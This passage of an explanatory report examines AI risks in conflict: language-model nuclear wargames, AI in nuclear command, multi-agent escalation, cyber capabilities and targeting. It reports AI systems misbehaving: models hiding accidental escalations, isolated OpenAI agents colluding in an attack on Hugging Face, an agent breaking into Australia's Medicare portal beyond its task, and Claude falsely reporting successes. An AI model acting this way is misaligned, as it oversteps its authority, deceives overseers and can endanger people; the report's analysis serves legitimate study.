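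Gemini identified the gap between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did, and on turn 19 it forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2, which was losing territory and had almost no time left, instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets". Under Payne's rules, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the model had chosen. By chance, this one went three steps further, to an attack on the capital and population centres that annihilated Gemini's country.

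Two of the three all-out wars happened by accident in this way. Gemini chose the other deliberately, on turn 4 of a game whose text warned of an imminent enemy first strike. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions the design of the accident rule and Payne's interpretation of it. The rule does make GPT-5.2 look more willing to destroy cities than it was. But real orders can also go wrong, and the models' behaviour afterwards is worrying. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation was unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. By contrast, President Kennedy wrote to Nikita Khrushchev in October 1962 to express regret after an American aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

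The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would nearly always have lost territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one. The game counted mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a country could destroy its rival's cities and win. A real attacker would have to expect retaliation from its rival's surviving submarines and missiles.

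### Models as advisers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested what eight American and Chinese language models would recommend when advising a country on nuclear decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

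In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, but nearly always the threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. These results are much more reassuring than Payne's headline figures. Threats aren't harmless, though, and in Payne's games they usually failed to make the opponent back down.

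The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore bring their commander opposite advice without knowing that the model's answer varies. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

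The country that models advised affected their choices more than the wording did. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some governments do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

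Touchent (2026) also used models as advisers in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, but got far more extreme results. He told nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory with no retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run, even when its side was already certain to win. From that winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs but never in Japanese.

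Adding a single instruction had an even bigger effect. When Touchent told Claude to write all its analysis in English, its launch rate from the same position rose from 40% to 93%. When he gave it the same English prompt but told it to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. He ran each condition only 30 times, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes it possible to compare them.

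| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader facing a nuclear rival | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader facing a nuclear rival | Crossed it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser in realistic scenarios | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser in a game with no retaliation | Recommended a launch in every English run |

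Payne's models play leaders, whereas real models would advise them, and critics can fairly object to this difference. But GPT-5.2 was both at its most restrained and at its most aggressive as an adviser, so the stakes, the rules and the time available seem to matter more than the role. Officials can't control all of these conditions in a real crisis, and a single test result gives little idea of how a model will behave when they change.

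### Whether users can make a model more cautious

Much of this research follows a 2024 wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each run, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. All the models escalated at first, some suddenly. The worst was a raw version of GPT-4, the only model its developer hadn't trained on feedback about which answers people preferred.

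Developers have since replaced all those models, so the 2024 rankings are out of date. The finding that models escalate unpredictably has held up better, since Jensen and colleagues still see large differences between runs with identical setups. Newer studies use real countries instead of invented ones, and they collect hundreds of thousands of answers instead of running a handful of games. Their results also date quickly, and none of these experiments covers GPT-6 Astra, for example.

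In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt the 2024 wargame to see whether an ordinary user could reduce escalation. They tried lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and adding short instructions to the prompt. They gave each country an escalation score for its actions, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

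| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

These changes are easy to make and have large effects. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions across all ten runs fell from about six to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

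Their evidence is too weak for that. They tested one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times under each condition and only in a scenario that began peacefully. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is cautious. It wouldn't help with GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game, where every English run ended in a launch. The main lesson is that users can steer these models easily, and an official who wanted a case for striking could steer one towards escalation.

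### The missing comparison with people

No humans played Payne's scenarios, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reported that his models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenario". Jensen and colleagues have no human answers either, and they list this as a limitation.

The closest comparison is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth, Anthony Corso and colleagues, who gave national security experts and language models the same wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses. But the game had no nuclear options, and the models tested are now old.

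No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't show how people would play a wargame, because real leaders were afraid of dying and players aren't. If experts played Payne's games under his rules, some of them would probably use nuclear weapons too. Until somebody tries this, nobody can say whether AI would be a more dangerous adviser than the people it might replace.

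Not all simulated crises end in war. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, but over several turns the players went no further than nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes to see what would make the players escalate further. They think nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation.

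### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise covers the order but not what the person giving it has read and heard beforehand, which AI could shape at four points.

AI could help decide whether early-warning signals amount to an attack. These signals come from satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track objects in flight. No country has recorded a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train such a system on missile tests and simulations. It might handle familiar false alarms well but still mistake a new kind for an attack.

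AI could also summarise intelligence. A model that reduces thousands of reports to one page has to leave out nearly everything. If it drops the report that explains a rival's troop movements as a planned exercise, the leader won't know that anything is missing.

Third, planning matters because leaders usually choose from options their staff prepare. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their prompts with "None of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of their answers about escalation. Most of the alternatives they proposed combined the original options or added conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A president given a list of three kinds of attack may never ask for such an alternative.

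Finally, AI could translate, interpret or draft messages between governments. Payne's models did not disclose their accidents, and an AI drafting a message could likewise leave out an admission of error. A tired official may find the draft firm and professional and send it, and the rival would then take a mistake for a deliberate attack.

At all four points a person still gives the order, but that person may have little chance to check the machine's work, especially given automation bias. The Federation of American Scientists classes AI systems close to nuclear command as high-risk. It recommends independent review, records of what the systems did, and tests of how people behave when using them.

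### A decision in minutes

Kennedy's advisers had 13 days in 1962, and Payne puts their recorded meetings at 43 hours. A government that detects incoming missiles has far less time, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. The other figures in this timeline are invented to illustrate how those minutes might be used if a leader wanted to launch land-based missiles before the attack could destroy them.

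| Step | Without AI | With faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Officers check the warning against other sensors | Minutes 1 to 9 | Minutes 1 to 5 |
| Advisers reach the leader and explain the options | Minutes 9 to 13 | Minutes 5 to 7 |
| The leader decides | Minutes 13 to 20 | Minutes 7 to 20 |
| The order goes out and the missiles leave | Minutes 20 to 25 | Minutes 20 to 25 |
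| The enemy's warheads arrive | Minute 30 | Minute 30 |

In this example, AI nearly doubles the leader's time to think, from seven minutes to 13. The extra six minutes would help if the leader used them to question the warning, but four of them come from time officers would otherwise have spent looking for a mistake.

The benefit disappears if the missiles come from a submarine close to the coast and arrive in 15 minutes. The leader would then have to decide by minute 5, but wouldn't receive the options until minute 13, or minute 7 with AI. The government could meet the deadline only by skipping the checks or preparing a response in advance, and it would be tempted to let AI do more. GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games is a warning against this, because it was most aggressive when time was running out and it was losing.

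A country doesn't have to launch before the enemy's warheads land if enough of its forces would survive an attack. Missile submarines at sea can survive, so their government can wait to find out whether the attack is real. This improves safety more than a few extra minutes to decide would, as long as AI doesn't make the submarines easy to find.

### How AI might calm a crisis

One of Payne's games supports the more hopeful view. Claude and Gemini were both told that the enemy was about to strike first and that hesitation meant annihilation. Claude opened by pulling its forces back, because its intelligence on the enemy was only "moderate with significant gaps", and Gemini de-escalated in response. By turn 4 Claude had recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it held back again. A frightened government would benefit from an adviser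 who pointed this out. But Claude's caution didn't last, and it later built up its own threats and won.

Better warning systems could help more directly. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had to rely largely on his own judgement to reject a satellite alarm. A system that compared satellite data, radar data and past false alarms within seconds could have given him much better grounds for rejecting it.

AI that made false alarms rarer could still lead to more mistaken launches, because leaders would have more reason to believe each alarm. Suppose that in a severe crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in 1,000, and that the warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 50% chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to 91%. If leaders then became more than ten times as likely to launch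 when an alarm came, there would be more mistaken launches than under the old system.

Governments could avoid this by using AI mainly to find reasons to doubt an alarm, and by requiring people to confirm any attack independently. The AI's mistakes would then more often delay a response than start a war, and a country with submarines at sea can accept that delay. Elbaum and Panter point to another use with much less risk, which is running far more wargames than human players could. Planners could look for dangerous misunderstandings long before a crisis, when they have time to discard bad advice.

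## AI systems acting against AI systems

Two automated systems responding to each other can exchange hundreds of moves before a person has read the first alert. Someone watching them has less time to react than a leader with a few minutes to answer a nuclear warning. Testing each system separately won't show what they will do together, because each one's behaviour depends on the other's.

### Why speed matters

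Suppose one country's AI system answers every hostile act with a response 20% stronger, and a rival country's system answers with one 10% weaker. Each full exchange still makes the conflict 8% more intense, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If an exchange takes four seconds, the conflict is about three times as intense after a minute and 320 times as intense after five minutes. Governments that completed one exchange a day would take 75 days to reach that level, which would give them many chances to stop.

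Real weapons and targets would run out sooner, but the example shows that one restrained side may not be enough. If that side responded with 20% less force than it received, each exchange would multiply the intensity by 0.96 and the conflict would die down. Designers could therefore prevent such a spiral if they knew how the rival's system responds, but rivals keep that secret.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

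*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways groups of AI systems can fail into three kinds.

Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then tested whether the two could make way for an emergency vehicle. The models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without this training. Two allies' air defences could interfere with each other for similar reasons, even if each worked perfectly alone.

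Conflict happens when systems with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Wars, lawsuits and overfishing are all examples. In one test that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake, and even the most advanced models kept the resources from collapsing only 54% of the time.

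AI systems collude when they cooperate even though people don't want them to. The standard example is companies' pricing software keeping prices high. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this definition less closely. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

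More capable AI systems should miscoordinate less, since they can communicate better. But they could make conflict and collusion worse, because they would be better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's interests. Hammond and colleagues also think AI might avoid some of the misjudgements that start wars, though the wargames with language models give little reason to count on this yet.

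### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of fast automated systems worsening each other's effects comes from the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

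Two American market regulators reconstructed what happened in the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The sell program starts |
| 2:45:27 | The E-mini has lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy have fallen below 1% of their level that morning; the exchange pauses trading |
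| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The sell program stops |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, but they don't hold much for long. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that the E-mini's short-term middlemen, including these traders, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Once the high-frequency traders had enough, they began selling to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

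The sell program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. It was set to sell 9% of volume, so 27,000 contracts changing hands would lead it to sell about 2,400 more, though hardly anyone new had bought. Nothing had malfunctioned. The sell program followed its instructions, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading didn't change when prices fell.

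The pause lasted only five seconds, and it stopped the crash without anyone having to find the cause first. The exchange's software started it automatically because the next trades could have moved the price by more than a set amount. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the market reopened with an auction. Buyers came back and prices recovered, even though the sell program kept running for another five minutes.

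But the pause covered only the E-mini. Some shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' starting prices. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June regulators approved a five-minute trading halt, on all American exchanges at once, for any share in the scheme whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

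Although the market records every trade, the regulators didn't publish their full explanation until 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Prosecutors later blamed the crash partly on a London trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel, but some researchers doubt that he could have caused it.

### Why a war has no shared halt

The exchange could stop all E-mini trading at once because every trade went through its computers. Two opposing armies have no shared system that could stop them both. A commander who switches off an automated defence can't be sure that the enemy has done the same, and may lose the equipment or soldiers it was protecting.

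A battlefield also has nothing like a market price, which everyone can see and which can trigger a halt automatically. Each side knows its own losses but has to guess at the enemy's. A pause helped the market because buyers could profit by coming back, but a pause in fighting may just give the enemy time to reload.

Computer networks have the same problem. A victim can disconnect its own systems, but the attacker can move on to another target, and disconnecting a hospital or power station may do as much harm as the attack.

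A country can still limit its own systems without anyone else's agreement. It could let them block an attack automatically but require a person to approve any counterattack. This makes a spiral much less likely but slows the defence. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, recommends human approval for high-impact actions by AI agents used in cyber defence, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

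### What AI can already do in cyber operations

Conflict between AI systems is closest to happening in cyber operations, because the attackers and their targets are already software. The British AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. In the institute's May 2026 results, a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of 10 attempts.

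Before April 2025 no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks, which test single skills. A year later Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. But the simulated networks are small, the attacker starts with access to them, nobody defends them, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The results are therefore much better evidence of how models would perform against neglected company networks than against a well-defended military one.

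The institute has also tested what models do without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Its 2025 framework reserved that level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, seven months earlier. It gives only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. OpenAI made the classification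 itself, and the British simulations can't confirm it because they have no defenders.

States have already used less capable models. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes how hackers used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported successes it hadn't had, so the hackers needed to check its work. This was misuse, since people chose the targets, but they left most of the individual steps to Claude.

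### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw. AI makes this worse if attackers can use a new flaw before defenders fix it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That figure needs checking because it comes from a politician, but defenders can be slow to respond. Services Australia, which is responsible for the country's public health insurance, took five days and 15 hours to take an affected website offline after it received an email about a flaw in September 2026.

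Defenders have advantages too. They can search their own code before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. They can also get the best models first if developers give them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The British government has begun testing frontier models in its own cyber defence because, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), simulated environments provide only a limited understanding of how models perform in practice.

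Much depends on how many serious flaws remain, which can be estimated by comparing independent searches. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 80 are the same, the program probably has about 125 in total (100 × 100 ÷ 80). The teams have found 120 of them, so only about five are left. If just 10 are the same, the program probably has about 1,000. The teams have found 190 of them, so about 810 are left for an attacker.

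A large overlap would therefore favour defence, though it may be misleadingly large if similar models look in the same places. It would also help to run the British simulations with AI defenders, compare the costs of attack and defence, and measure how quickly real organisations install fixes. At present, AI probably helps defenders more than attackers at a rich software company that can fix its own products, but helps attackers more at a public agency with old systems and a small security team. Governments depend on both kinds of organisation. If attackers keep the advantage, governments will feel more pressure to break into a rival's networks before a crisis begins, a pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

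### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June one of OpenAI's internal agents, working on a question about medical spending, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. OpenAI later emailed Services Australia about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

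| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
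| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

The agent viewed non-public files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* puts the delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June.

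On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, and will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no existing law. The review also suggests requiring incidents to be reported within a time limit, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review does not yet create that duty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the recommendations without the findings behind them. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the remedies address what went wrong.

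### How a rival could mistake an accident for an attack

Australia is an American ally, the data was not very sensitive, and the company admitted what had happened. Suppose instead that the agent had entered a Chinese government network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese analysts would have seen software from an American company try one government system, fail, move to another, look for non-public files and leave something behind, which is exactly what an intelligence service might do.

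The company's records would contain the clearest evidence of an accident, because they show what task the agent had and what it did to complete it. The company may not have looked at them yet. If Beijing had asked Washington about the intrusion in July, American officials could have honestly said they knew nothing, but they would have had to change that answer in September.

Hugging Face faced a similar problem on a shorter timescale. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July and it disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Four days of not knowing who attacked could be far too long for a government that thinks a war may be starting. Hundreds of agents working together would also look much more like a planned operation than a mistake.

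A denial wouldn't help much, because a guilty government would deny it too. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. If Washington would deny a deliberate attack in either case, Beijing should still put the chance of one at 50% after hearing the denial. Detailed records would be more useful. If Washington could produce convincing records after 90% of accidents but could fake them after only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving them should lower Beijing's estimate to 10%. But the records might contain secrets about the model, so the company would be reluctant to hand them to a rival state.

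This is one way a model acting on its own could start a conflict between states. Nobody would have ordered the original intrusion, but a government would decide to retaliate, or an automated defence it had switched on would do so.

The danger is easy to exaggerate. States routinely break into each other's networks without going to war, and governments usually investigate before they respond. None of the known incidents in 2026 led to retaliation between states. A mistake would be much more dangerous if the agent entered a system that warns of missile attacks, or if the victim was in a crisis and already believed an attack was coming.

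Faster notification would help, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line that American officials plan to set up with China. But a government can use such a line to explain an accident only after somebody has noticed it. In the Australian case, up to 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, so a strict deadline for reporting known incidents would have removed less than half of the delay. Developers would also need to monitor their agents' activity on outside networks in real time and be able to stop the agents.

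## Whether AI is fit for targeting and weapons

An army can't undo a missile strike on the wrong building the way a company can shut down an AI agent that has entered the wrong network. How far soldiers can rely on AI depends on the task, and attacking a target involves several very different tasks.

### From sensor to strike

American forces divide an attack on a moving or newly discovered target into six steps. Suppose they are looking for a mobile missile launcher near a town.

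| Step | What happens | Where AI can help | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts notice a possible launcher | Image recognition scans drone pictures; a language model searches intercepted messages | A fuel lorry looks like a launcher |
| Fix | They confirm what it is and where | Software compares several sensors | The same decoy fools two sensors |
| Track | They follow it | Tracking software passes it from one camera to the next | The software switches to a similar lorry at a junction |
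| Target | Staff pick a weapon and estimate civilian harm; a commander approves | A language model summarises the evidence and drafts options | The summary leaves out a school next door |
| Engage | The weapon flies to the target | Autonomous guidance steers the last stretch | The weapon homes in on another vehicle |
| Assess | Staff work out what the weapon hit | Image recognition compares pictures from before and after | The software counts a burnt lorry as a launcher |

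Image recognition software that does well in tests can still produce mostly false targets when real targets are rare. Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, and 10 of them are launchers. Software that recognises 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles would flag nine or ten launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so fewer than one in ten flagged vehicles would be a launcher.

Autonomous guidance is the easiest of these uses to test, because engineers can fly the same weapon at the same kind of vehicle many times. A language model that summarises intelligence is much harder to test, because every set of reports is different and an incomplete summary reads as smoothly as a complete one.

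### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires only that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

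The directive does set up real checks. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops use it. They have to verify that it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise breaks off or asks the operator. Testing must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. But the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and some weapons don't need it at all:

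- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected;
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

An operator can select a particular formation of tanks as a target, but a model of tank is too broad a category. A drone sent to hunt for any tank of one model therefore counts as autonomous and needs approval.

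The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines or software that isn't part of a weapon. So a language model could propose 1,000 targets a day to officers without any senior review, even if the officers approved nearly all of them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

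On 5 June, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking how he would limit the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' room for judgement. The deadline passed in early September. According to a Washington Post report relayed in Russian by RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, the new version still hadn't appeared by the end of that month.

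Pentagon projects don't always follow even the existing guidelines. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once troops were using it. The directive is meant to prevent weapons from going unmonitored after delivery. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts. Ten officials are too few to show how common these problems are, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

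### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps at the "engage" step. A pilot picks a target through the drone's camera, and the drone steers itself over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in a 2025 report for CSIS that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would explain why both armies want the technology. An expert quoted by Good Morning America said Russia had used lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine. This is hard to verify from outside, because a drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot aimed.

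The best-known reports about Gaza concern choosing people as targets. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a manual check of several hundred names had suggested about 10% were wrong. According to their accounts, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, and the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant.

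The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts differ more on how the software was used than on what it was, since a database that ranks names becomes a target list if officers treat it as one.

Khlaaf and colleagues note that Lavender and the related systems Gospel and Where's Daddy weren't built on the kind of general-purpose model that runs a chatbot. But the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used commercial models of that kind to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which it could then check against its own targeting systems. A mistranslation could therefore put someone in danger even if the targeting system worked perfectly. That September, Microsoft cut off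 an Israeli intelligence unit from some of its services because of mass surveillance, not the choice of targets.

By 2026 a chatbot was reportedly helping to choose targets as well. The Washington Post, according to RTVI, reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every 90 seconds. This would be alarming if the chatbot found them all from raw intelligence, but much less so if it sorted a list that planners had spent years preparing. Anthropic had rejected a contract that removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but suggesting targets for people to approve is a different use.

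The Pentagon says its AI doesn't "autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The same story mentions a strike on an elementary school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon has announced an investigation, which should establish whether AI had any part in choosing that target. If it did, it would be useful to know what the officer who approved the strike saw, and for how long.

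### How well people check a machine

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half had a computer that warned them of problems and was usually right. These students missed 41% of the problems the computer failed to warn them about, compared with 3% for the students who had no computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though their other instruments correctly showed that it was wrong.

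In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking AI advice than no course.

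Past accidents with automated weapons are also a warning. In 2003, American Patriot air defence systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Crews were supposed to supervise the system, but they had very little time to question its output.

### When approval becomes a formality

A simple calculation shows how much review time matters. Suppose an AI system nominates 1,000 targets a day and 10% are wrong. Reviewers never reject a correct target, and every five minutes of checking per target catches half of the remaining mistakes. Each officer reviews targets for 10 hours a day, and the army strikes every target they approve.

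| Review per target | Officers needed | Wrong strikes per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 95 |
| 1 minute | 2 | 87 |
| 5 minutes | 9 | 50 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 2 |

An officer's approval is a formality if replacing it with an automatic "yes" would change almost nothing. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target prevents only about five of every 100 wrong strikes. Fifty officers would prevent nearly all of them, and a large military could easily afford that many.

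Commanders may prefer to use the same staff to approve more targets. Ten officers reviewing 100 targets a day could spend an hour on each and would hardly ever approve a wrong one. With 1,000 targets, they would have six minutes for each and approve about 44 wrong strikes a day. With 5,000, they would have 72 seconds for each and approve about 423. Halving the system's error rate would still leave 212 wrong strikes, so better AI could easily lead to more of them if it also produced more targets.

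Giving an officer more time to review a target won't help if the officer sees only a summary that contains the mistake, so reviewers also need the original pictures and reports. An army could test its reviewers by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many they reject. If they reject only one in 20, human review adds very little protection.

### Systems that learn the wrong goal

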